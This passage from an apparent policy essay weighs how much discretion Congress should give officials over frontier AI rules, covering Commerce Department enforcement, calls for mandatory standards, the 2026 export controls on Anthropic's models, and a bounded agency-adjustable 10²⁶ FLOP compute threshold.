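Discretion can also make enforcement too weak. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both give the Commerce Department a central role. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Commerce agents investigated a major Nvidia customer for suspected chip smuggling for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. The department said it had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. Legislators who want strict rules also face the problem that, until January 2029, the officials writing them would work for a president who opposes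 most of them.

Advocates of binding rules reply that somebody will have discretion whatever Congress does. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", must set mandatory standards. If a statute only makes a developer follow its own safety plan, the developer decides how strict the plan is, though it has a large financial interest in that decision and voters cannot remove it.

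The administration's actions in 2026 also show that officials can have discretion over AI even if an AI law gives them none. In June, they used export controls to stop Anthropic's models, without any AI safety statute. A law with published criteria might therefore restrain officials more than the current arrangement. Anthropic's draft takes this approach and leaves the final decision to a judge, but a judge may be slow or may misunderstand the evidence.

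Legislators could also give an agency discretion within fixed limits. For example, a statute could set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and let the agency change it by up to a factor of three each year, with published reasons and a right to appeal. The agency could then keep pace with efficiency gains of up to threefold a year, but would have to ask the legislature for permission to make larger changes if gains came faster. An official who wanted to hurt one company would have limited power to do so by changing the threshold, because it applies to every company.
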